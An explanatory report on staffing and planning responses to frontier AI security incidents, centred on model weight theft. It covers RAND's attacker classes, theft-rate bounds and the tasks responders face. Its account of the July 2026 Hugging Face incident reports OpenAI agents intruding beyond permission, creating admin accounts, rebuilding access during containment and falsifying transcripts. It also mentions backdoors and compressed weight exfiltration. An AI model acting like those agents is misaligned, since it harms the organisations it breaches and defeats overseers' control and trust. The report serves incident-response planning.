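# Planning Response Capacity for Frontier AI Security Incidents

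## What is a frontier AI security incident, and what does capacity to respond mean?

A frontier AI security incident occurs when an attacker, an insider or an AI system breaches the security or terms of use of one of the world's most capable AI models. Response capacity is the people, money, equipment and legal authority that governments and companies hold ready for such an incident.

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Violations of security policies and acceptable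 use policies count too.

The AI field added the word "frontier". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for general-purpose systems at or near the leading edge of development, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

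### Model weights, and why a theft is hard to undo

Model weights are the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until a model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying for the data, research and months of training that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

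Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control, by an outsider or an insider. The developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels leaked card numbers. Leaked patient records cannot be taken back either, but they are only information, whereas weights are a working product that their new holder can run and change.

Stolen weights are worrying mainly because the thief can run the model with weaker safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken that tendency with further training. Others are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the stolen file. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stolen weights to openly published ones, except that the stolen ones may come without any of the mitigations.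 The thief also has no reputation, licence or customers to lose.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US federal government's readiness, that model weights cannot be "unreleased" once they are out. Police might seize a laptop with a copy on it, but nobody could show that it was the only one. They infer that most emergency preparation for theft should go into prevention. That balance seems right, but response still has some value, and they also recommend a dedicated AI emergency unit, written plans and regular drills.

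Model weights are a definite object to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Theft of know-how is a separate problem with its own defences, though a thief who has the weights can sometimes work out some of the know-how from them.

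### Four kinds of incident

Model weights are a large file that a thief has to get out of the building, and this shapes the response to a theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an outsider who has already broken into the server and must send the weights out over its network. An insider could carry them out on a drive.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It can copy abilities without copying weights, and it needs no break-in because a competitor can open accounts, ask many questions and train on the answers. Where the developer's terms forbid this, it falls under the acceptable-use part of the NIST definition. Distillation and weight theft can look alike to the developer. The attacker in *Aggressive Compression* also opens fake accounts and collects the model's responses, but those responses contain pieces of the weights. A team that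 mistook this for distillation would close the accounts and miss the intruder on the server.

Sabotage is the deliberate corruption of a model or its training. One form is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Another is a hidden flaw that stays inactive until a trigger activates it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a response to the second form. Responders first revoke the system's credentials and cut its outside connections, which they can do before locating the flaw. Then they rebuild each changeable part from a clean, separately protected source. Comparing the weights with an earlier version is not enough, since the flaw may be in stored memory, start-up instructions or a plug-in.

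In the fourth kind, an AI agent acts outside its permitted scope. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Such an incident can happen without a human attacker. In July 2026, an agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) traces that agent to OpenAI's internal tests. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the incident would also count as theft. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models already asks developers to guard against such copying, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

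Who responds depends largely on who controls the affected systems, and on what anyone can still reverse.

| Kind of incident | Who acts first | Who else has a part | What they can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The developer's security team; the cloud provider that runs the servers | Police, intelligence agencies, and diplomats if the copy goes abroad | Little, once a full copy is out |
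| Distillation | The developer's team that polices accounts | Lawyers; regulators where a law applies | Access to the original, but not what the imitator has already learned |
| Sabotage | The developer's engineers | Customers who run the model; software suppliers; the national cybersecurity agency | Most of it, if a clean copy exists |
| Agent outside its scope | The organisation that runs the agent | The organisations whose systems it entered; the national cybersecurity agency | The agent's access, but not always the damage |

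Incident response involves more than the security team inside each organisation. Nelson and colleagues list executives, who may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, along with lawyers, press officers, personnel departments and building security. Governments also have a role, partly because of who the attackers are. Gekker and colleagues judge that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that interest. Their judgement is still hard to dispute, since no company can question a foreign government or arrest its agents.

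Legal definitions are narrower than technical ones, and they affect whether an agency hears of an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights meets that definition only when death or bodily injury results, so if a state stole a model and kept it, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was harmed. As summarized in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the European rules have no such condition and require a report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights.

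### The stages of a response

Incident response has five stages: preparation, detection, containment, recovery and learning, though emergency planners and security teams divide them differently. NIST's 2012 guide drew them as a circle, with lessons from one incident used to prepare for the next. Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and in their revised model organisations share lessons as they find them, during the response.

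Preparation covers everything that must exist before an incident, such as plans, contracts, trained people and records. Records are easy to neglect, but the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (text at the Future of Life Institute) warns that the information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that some of it may be gone by the time a developer learns of the event. Detection means noticing that something has happened and establishing what it was. Containment stops the harm from spreading.

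When someone steals a model's weights, how the developer can contain the theft depends on whether the copying has finished. While it is under way, the developer's engineers can cut the connection on their own network and may keep most of the file from leaving. Once the whole file is out, containment means limiting what the holder can do with it on other people's computers, possibly in another country, which requires outside cooperation and often legal authority.

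The recovery stage fits theft poorly compared with the other stages. After sabotage, a company restores a clean version and returns to work. After a theft, the developer's own copy is intact and the service may never have stopped, so there may be nothing to restore except the defences the thief got through. The learning stage then involves more work than usual, because other developers may share the same weakness. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes making the learning stage compulsory by allowing a government agency to require every relevant developer to improve its security after an incident.

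### Capability, capacity and target

In emergency planning, a capability is something responders can do, and capacity is how much of that capability they have. A capability target is a stated level of performance to plan for, usually specifying an action, a quantity and a time limit.

Suppose a thief is running stolen weights on computers rented from cloud providers, and a law lets a government agency order a provider to shut a customer down. The agency's capability consists of this legal power and someone who knows how to use it. Without such a law, the agency can only ask, and whether the provider agrees may depend on its contract with the customer. The agency's capacity includes the staff who identify the customer, draft the order and confirm that the machines have stopped. A target would be to shut down the thief's accounts at ten providers within six hours.

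An agency can have the capability to respond but lack the capacity. In an invented example, the target is ten orders in six hours, and a team of three needs two hours for each order. One team would complete three orders in that time, seven short of the target. Meeting the target would take four teams, or twelve people, all reachable when the alarm comes.

Published proposals often contain only part of a target. The outline of Ortega's scheme requires a developer to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency's own task is to coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, but the outline sets no quantity or deadline for this, so it gives no basis for deciding how many people the agency needs.

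An organisation's response capacity can include people it does not permanently employ. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between incident handlers on staff, handlers on contract, and handlers whom a partner, a parent organisation or the police can provide when needed. Planners use "surge capacity" to mean extra people or resources that an organisation can bring in for a limited time.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and two separate unknowns

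An incident's response demand is the work it creates, measured here by the number of responders needed at the peak. Planners want to match capacity to demand, and in some fields they can. A motor insurer does not know which drivers will crash next year, but it can estimate from long records how many will and what the repairs will cost. The insurer faces risk in the strict sense, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known.

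Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Even if planners agreed on the probability of theft, they could disagree about the model, for example about whether cutting off rented computers would hinder a state that owns its own. One planner would then think the twelve people in the example above were put to good use, while another would think they were useless.

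In planning under such conditions, a "reasonable worst case" is a severe version of an event that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. It is milder than the worst anyone can imagine. A "signpost" is an observation that planners agree in advance will trigger a review or a change of plan.

The number of people a response would need is one of the unknowns, and three invented cases illustrate the possible range. In these cases, the response needs 20 people at its peak if the developer interrupts the copying of the weights, 60 if a state secretly holds a complete copy, and 200 if someone publishes the weights for anyone to download. These figures are not based on any measurement or survey. They are used to compare different ways of planning on the same problem.

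When an incident will happen is a separate unknown from how many people the response will need. NIST's guide treats another cybersecurity incident as inevitable and its date as uncertain, but it is referring to incidents of every kind, so its claim doesn't establish that the theft of a frontier model is inevitable. A planner who knew that the next theft would need 60 people would still not know whether to hire them this year or in five years. Both the timing and the number of people affect the cost, since keeping 20 people on standby for ten years takes as many years of salary as keeping 200 for one.

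The two are also not fully independent. A theft three years from now would probably involve a more capable model than a theft today, and that alone might make the response larger.

Even if both unknowns were resolved, a planner would need more than a single headcount. The plan has to specify how much of each kind of capacity to hold and by when. A response may need engineers to trace a copy across rented servers and lawyers to sign a legal order, and neither group can do the other's work. Some kinds of capacity also take far longer to build than others. An agency can sign a contract with a security firm in weeks, but a legislature may take years to create a new legal power.

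## How much is known about the likelihood and scale of weight theft?

Nobody but the attackers knows how often frontier model weights are stolen. As of late November 2026, no government or leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights. Thefts may be rare, or victims may not be detecting or disclosing them. Instead of a count, planners have two old leaks, some near misses, expert judgements from 2024 and a good deal of data about distillation.

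### The public record

In 2024, RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked. The first was in early 2023, when Meta was sharing Llama's weights with approved researchers and someone posted a copy for anyone to download. The second involved the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of an early customer.

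In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers. The leaks are good evidence that people with legitimate access sometimes pass weights on, but they are little help in estimating how often attackers get through the defences of a company that does not share its weights.

The closest recent case is at a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that the intruders reached datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing a Bloomberg story, adds that they could also see some partially created models. If those files included weights, this was a kind of weight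 theft, but neither account connects the files to a leading developer's unreleased model.

Intruders have also got part of the way into the leading developers. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) entered Anthropic's internal chat system through flaws in other companies' products, according to thezvi's AI newsletter *AI #192*. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of secrets (passwords and keys that give people and programs access to other systems) stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Neither event was a weight theft, but either could plausibly be the first stage of one.

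*Anthropic vs Alibaba*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, mentions that the White House suspects China has already had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. "Access" could equally mean a copy of the weights or a login, so this is not a confirmed theft either.

### RAND's expert judgements

The most detailed evidence on likelihood is opinion. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It lists 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and scores each route for five classes of attacker. The scores run from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%).

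| RAND's class of attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Routes with the top score, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | 1, with limited skill | Several days | $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2: lone professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 0 |
| OC3: crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 (an insider has fewer resources but better access) | Several months | $1 million | 2 |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state or similar body | 100 | A year | $10 million | 9 |
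| OC5: top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 20 |

Bribing staff or winning their cooperation, for example, scores 1 for both kinds of lone attacker, 4 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, and 5 for the top class of attacker.

RAND asked its experts to estimate these percentages for an average technology company with only widely available protections, and a frontier developer presumably has better ones. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even with several steps still to go, so the percentages are not the probability of a theft. If a theft took three steps and each had a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about 34% of the time.

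Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of theft. A route with a 20% chance of success has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. The annual rate of theft therefore depends heavily on how many attempts attackers make, which RAND does not estimate. It says only that the strongest states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year across targets of every kind.

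The method has weaknesses of its own. The researchers collected initial estimates, showed the experts draft scores and then held workshops where they could debate them in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion because some of the feedback was not numerical. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, which is a problem for planners because states get nearly all of the top scores.

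RAND suspects that the scores are, if anything, too low. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. A list of routes drawn mainly from publicly known attacks will therefore miss some of the methods those states use.

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. At SL3, for instance, the few people with access to the weights work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND offers the measures as starting points, not as a certification scheme. If planners knew each developer's level, they could at least say which classes of thief to worry about.

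All of this dates from 2024, and some of it is outdated. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models would make copying easier to notice or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, from January 2026, undermines that assumption, since a compressed copy is smaller and takes less time to send. The break-ins at Anthropic's chat system and OpenAI's secret store are newer and raise concerns about developers' security, but they are isolated incidents involving the systems around the weights and don't show whether either company is at SL2 or SL4. An independent assessment of each developer against RAND's levels would be much more informative.

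### What the distillation campaigns can show

There is far more evidence of distillation than of weight theft. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning about distillation, according to the news site MeriTalk. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.) The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies reached the models through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one.

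The advisory is imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until August of that year. The general accusation may well be right, but the details need to be treated with care.

Anthropic has given the most specific numbers. It told US lawmakers that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude models through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, as Punto Informatico reports, citing Reuters. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy human user could match, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* compares this with campaigns disclosed in February: 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, and 16.4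 million by Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Even if every figure is accurate, this evidence includes no weight thefts. According to Punto Informatico, Alibaba did not obtain Claude's weights, source code or training data. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes the campaigns revealed in February as relying on fraudulent accounts and ways around the developers' defences. Being very good at those methods does not mean a company can break into a guarded server.

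Distillation is also more visible to the developer than weight theft. Every distillation query passes through the developer's own systems, where staff can search for patterns months later. A thief who copies the weights may delete the traces, so a developer that finds many distillation campaigns could still miss a theft.

The campaigns show that several companies badly want the capabilities of frontier models, which might make theft more likely. But Alibaba's 28.8 million questions to Claude are weak evidence that it did not have Claude's weights last spring, because a company that had them would have less reason to ask. They are not evidence either way about whether an intelligence agency has stolen weights without sharing them with industry.

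Distillation was among the 38 routes RAND scored, and recent campaigns offer one check on those scores. In 2024 the experts gave it a 2 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, meaning a 20–40% chance of success, and a 3 for the strongest states. Two years later, US agencies attribute successful campaigns to six commercial firms. RAND may have meant a closer imitation than these firms achieved, and it warned that the score was liable to change quickly. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat the 2024 table as current.

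### What follows from no confirmed thefts

If weight thefts were very frequent, at least one would probably have come to light by now. Statisticians can therefore use the absence of recorded thefts to estimate an upper limit on how often they occur.

Suppose that each developer suffers thefts at a constant average rate of λ per year, and that thefts at different developers are independent. Count one developer watched for one year as a developer-year. The chance of seeing no thefts in n developer-years is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

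e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If six developers have gone four years without a theft, the record covers 24 developer-years. The upper bound on the theft rate is then 3/24, or 0.125 thefts a year for each developer. That is one theft every eight years at each company, or one every 16 months among the six. At any higher rate, a record this long with no thefts would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, but a true rate of zero would also fit the record.

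This calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If developers detect and disclose only a quarter of thefts, the bound rises fourfold to 0.5 thefts per developer per year. The six developers could then have suffered about 12 thefts in four years without any becoming public.

The figure of a quarter is invented, and it may be too high for thefts by states. RAND notes that most state intruders remain in a system for years before anyone finds them, and California's reporting law does not cover a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone. Small changes in the assumptions change the bound substantially.

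| Assumption, for six developers over four years | Calculation | Upper bound, thefts per developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every theft becomes public at once | 3 ÷ 24 | 0.125 |
| Every theft becomes public, but only after two years | 3 ÷ 12 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of thefts become public | 3 ÷ (24 × 0.25) | 0.5 |
| One theft in 20 becomes public | 3 ÷ (24 × 0.05) | 2.5 |
| Every theft becomes public, and each one hits all six developers | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
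| Every theft becomes public, and there has been one | 4.74 ÷ 24 | 0.20 |

An upper bound of 2.5 thefts per developer per year rules out almost no rate that a planner would take seriously. A single confirmed theft would raise the first bound only from 0.125 to 0.20, although it would also rule out a rate of zero.

The assumption of a constant rate is hard to defend, because frontier models are worth more to a thief than they were four years ago and attackers have better tools. In November 2026, attackers apparently used an AI-driven hacking framework, ARTEX, against both an unclassified US intelligence system and a Defense Department cyber command, according to press reports collected in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Developers may have improved their defences over the same period, but the average rate over the past four years is still not an upper limit on next year's rate.

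Independence is also doubtful, because AI companies share suppliers. Greig reports that the intruders in the second Fireworks breach came in through a cloud provider, and that the workplace software company Notion then had to tell some of its customers that the Fireworks breaches had affected them. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Slack for chat, according to thezvi. One flaw in a shared product could expose several developers in the same week. In the extreme case where every theft hits all six developers, four years of records amount to only four observations, and the bound is the 0.75 in the table. Responders would also face six emergencies at once.

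Planners who want a best guess rather than a ceiling have to add a belief about the rate from before the record began. Treating all rates as equally likely gives an average of 1/24, or about 0.04 thefts per developer per year. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.02. Planners cannot tell from the data which is better, so half or more of the estimate can come from a choice of convention.

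Forecasters could estimate the probability of theft directly. RAND's scores are not forecasts of this kind, because the experts judged methods of attack and set no date by which a theft would happen. A proper forecasting question needs a defined event, a deadline and some way to settle the answer. The last is difficult for weight theft because only public thefts can settle the question. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that someone will publicly confirm a theft within two years. If a quarter of thefts become public in that time, the same model implies about a 34% chance that at least one theft takes place, more than three times the panel's figure.

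### How bad would a theft be?

Even with a reliable estimate of how often thefts occur, the harm from each theft would be uncertain, and there are no confirmed thefts from which to measure losses. The harm depends mainly on what the stolen model can do. Stealing a model that finds unknown software flaws would cause different harm from stealing one that mostly writes fluent prose, and models change so fast that last year's estimate of the harm may no longer hold.

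It also depends on who the thief is and how much computing power they have. Running a model is cheap at a small scale. RAND cites a 2024 estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, which puts a billion tokens at under $5,000. A criminal group that wants help with a few break-ins could easily afford that. A state that wants to use the model across its armed forces, or train it further, needs data centres full of specialised chips, and may already have them.

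The value of stolen weights also depends on how long the thief's advantage lasts. If an openly available model will match the stolen one in 12 months, a thief with spare chips has most of a year's lead, while a thief who needs nine months to find enough chips has three months. The distillation campaigns are better evidence about the length of this lead than about the rate of theft. NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens the time a company needs to develop a frontier model, and that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, to train its Kimi-K3. If rivals catch up faster, stolen weights lose their exclusive value sooner. The danger does not necessarily shrink, because by then more people have a model with the same abilities.

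Likelihood and severity are probably linked, too. The attackers most able to steal a well-guarded model are also the ones with the computing power to exploit it and the skill to go unnoticed. The clean record is therefore stronger evidence against some of the three invented cases than others. People would almost certainly have noticed if someone had published a leading developer's weights, so the bound of 0.125 is reasonable for public release. For a secret copy held by a state, the bound could be 2.5 or higher. The bound for an interrupted theft falls somewhere in between, because the developer knows about the theft but may have no duty to disclose it.

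The record shows least about thefts that stay secret, and these could also be the most harmful. A state that quietly uses a stolen model for years might do more damage than a public leak of a model that open rivals are about to overtake. Yet in the invented figures, the secret copy needs 60 responders and the public leak needs 200, because staffing depends on how much responders can do, and they can do little about a well-hidden copy.

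## What work does a weight theft create for responders?

When a frontier developer suspects that someone has copied its model's weights, responders have eight main tasks. They confirm that copying occurred, establish what was taken and when, stop further loss, preserve evidence, identify the thief, notify the authorities, assess what the stolen model can do, and protect those it could harm. The tasks overlap, and several start within the first hour.

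Extra people speed up only some of this work. The rest depends on a legal order, a rare specialist or another organisation's records, so a team twice the size might not finish any sooner.

### The tasks in order

The entries below are judgements based on what each task involves, not measured times.

| Task | Likely owner | Urgency | Do more people speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that copying occurred | Developer's security team | Hours | Little; it needs the few engineers who know the storage system |
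| Establish what left and when | Security team and outside investigators | Days | Yes, if the records exist |
| Stop further loss | Developer's engineers; cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Little; it waits for someone with authority to shut systems down |
| Preserve evidence | Security team, outside investigators, lawyers | Hours, before any rebuilding | Somewhat |
| Identify the thief | Police and intelligence agencies | Weeks to years | Little; it waits for legal orders and other organisations' records |
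| Notify the authorities | Developer's lawyers and executives | Hours to days, partly set by law | No |
| Assess what the model can do | Developer's evaluation staff; government AI institutes | Days | Only if they have rare expertise |
| Protect those it could harm | National cybersecurity agency, regulators, software maintainers, the organisations at risk | Days to months | Yes, except where only a few people can fix the software |

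The first alarm is often ambiguous. A large transfer out of a server could be a theft, a scheduled backup or a researcher moving a model to another data centre. Two or three engineers who know the system may be able to tell which it is quickly if the developer was already recording who opened the files. If the developer kept no such record, investigators cannot recreate it afterwards, however many there are.

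Working out what was stolen takes longer. Investigators need to know which version of the model the thief copied, whether the copy is complete, and whether the thief also took the software that runs it. They also need to know when the thief finished copying, because that determines how long the thief has had to use the model. This work is easy to divide, since one person can search network logs while another checks employees' accounts.

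Stopping further loss depends more on having the authority to act than on the number of responders. One engineer can disconnect a server in minutes, but may first need permission from an executive who is asleep, because disconnecting it could halt a costly training run. Investigators sometimes prefer to leave an intruder connected for a while to learn more about them, but this is unlikely to be worth the risk while the intruder is still copying weights out.

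Preserving evidence can slow repairs. The quickest way to clean a server is to wipe and rebuild it, but that also destroys traces of the thief, so a forensic team has to copy the disks and logs first.

To identify the thief, the developer might trace the data to a rented server, but only the hosting company knows who rented it. That company may want a court order before it shares the name, and a request to another country could take months. Assigning more of the developer's staff to the case would not shorten the wait.

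A few lawyers and executives can handle notification. But a legal deadline may arrive before the investigators know much, so the first notice may have to state that the extent of the theft is unknown.

The developer will normally have tested the model before the theft, so evaluators should have results to build on. But those tests may have left the model's safeguards in place, and evaluators now have to find out what it can do once a thief has trained it to stop refusing requests. That work needs people who understand both AI models and threats such as attacks on power grids, and there are few of them.

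Many of these tasks involve more than one organisation, so someone should settle in advance who does what. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked response playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. Both rankings make sense, because a playbook costs little to write but doesn't supply the people or legal powers needed to carry it out.

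### What the Hugging Face incident measured

No theft of unreleased frontier weights has been confirmed, so the best measurements of the response work come from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI's agents were looking for material related to a test of their hacking ability, not a model's weights, but the response still involved most of the tasks above. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts.

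| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 0 |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems | 2 |
| 13 July | Last recorded action | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it | 7 |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 10 |
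| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 11 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 12 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside researchers publish theirs | 48 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion fairly quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and says the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Their activity stopped after about two and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of the timeline, several monitoring tools had raised alerts, but staff gave them too low a priority to connect them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts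 so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Attribution took another week and depended on the two companies comparing evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and it had seen the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. More investigators at either company might have found that company's evidence sooner, but they would still have needed the other company's evidence to attribute the intrusion.

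Eleven days is probably an optimistic estimate of how long identification would take in a weight theft, because the thief will not offer to share information.

Early accounts made the response look faster than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reported that both companies detected the activity at the same time. OpenAI later reported that the alert that started its investigation came on 19 July, six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face. An agency that bases its staffing plans on statements from the first week could easily underestimate how long detection takes.

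### How much there was to examine

Hugging Face recovered evidence of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the extract from its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of these actions led nowhere, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but investigators had to go through the failures to find the actions that worked.

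The responders also had many systems to check. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed in July that the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident, so there were more companies to notify. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, and a cautious responder would replace every one.

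Containment took repeated effort. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agents rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed one path. OpenAI's responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabling 311 file repositories they had used to communicate. OpenAI says it had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI took nine days to find every running version of a model on its own computers, where it had full authority, and finding copies on other people's computers would surely be harder.

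Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze its log of the attack and estimates that they did in hours forensic work that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked many of the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

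Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Decoder that defenders need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes, not an application process. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in saying this, but its own investigators had just run into the problem. A developer whose weights were stolen might also prefer a model it controls, to avoid sending its security logs to a competitor.

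*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the clearest measure of effort. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free, or about $22,000 per researcher per day.

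Wijk and colleagues needed AI assistants to cover the material in that time, but the assistants were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The evidence was also imperfect, because the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot. AI therefore reduces the number of people needed to search the logs, and a team of three with a large computing budget may do more than a team of 20 without one. But someone experienced still has to check the AI's conclusions.

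### Missed warnings and late notices

OpenAI had several chances to act before July. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others through an improvised message board and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, two days before the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

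International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an independent researcher also found traces of OpenAI agents sending unusual files to Hugging Face as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the activity found no evidence of a breach at that time.

More staff might not have changed the outcome, because people noticed and investigated some of these events. They lacked a rule for when to stop a test and a clear view of how the events were connected. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI improved this monitoring after learning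 exactly what it should have caught.

Both companies told outsiders fairly promptly once they knew what had happened. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by the time it disclosed the incident publicly, three days after the agents' last action. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Standard that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

An Australian case was much slower. An intruder gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The intrusion was discovered in August, and notification followed on 10 September. Depending on the exact days, discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and notification took another 10 to 40.

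Better monitoring could shorten the first delay but not necessarily the second, which may depend on lawyers, executives and how long it takes to identify the people affected. If a weight theft followed the Australian timetable, the thief would have had the model for at least 72 days before the people at risk were warned, and most of the protective work would start after that warning.

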